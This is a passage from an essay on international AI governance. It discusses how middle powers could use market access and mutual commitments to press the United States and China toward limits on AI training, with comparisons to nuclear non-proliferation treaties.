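Middle powers could use access to their markets as leverage, with less danger to themselves. Kumar observes that developers around the world take account of the European Union's AI rules because they want to sell there. If Europe, India and Japan would buy only from countries that accepted a training limit, American companies would have a commercial reason to lobby for one. Washington could respond by cutting off their access to American models again, and it might decide that keeping its lead over China was worth the lost sales.

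The middle powers are also divided. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in February but stayed out of WAICO, which Pakistan joined. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining Pax Silica within 48 hours of each other. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that in June the heads of the two companies proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, and that Canada was receptive. Washington can offer each country separate terms, as the nuclear powers did with states that wanted more than the NPT gave them.

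A treaty among middle powers alone might end up like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. But the United States and China need other countries to turn away AI companies that try to escape limits by moving abroad, and most of those countries would give up little today by promising to do so. They could make that promise to one another now, and offer it to the United States and China only in return for a limit on American and Chinese training.
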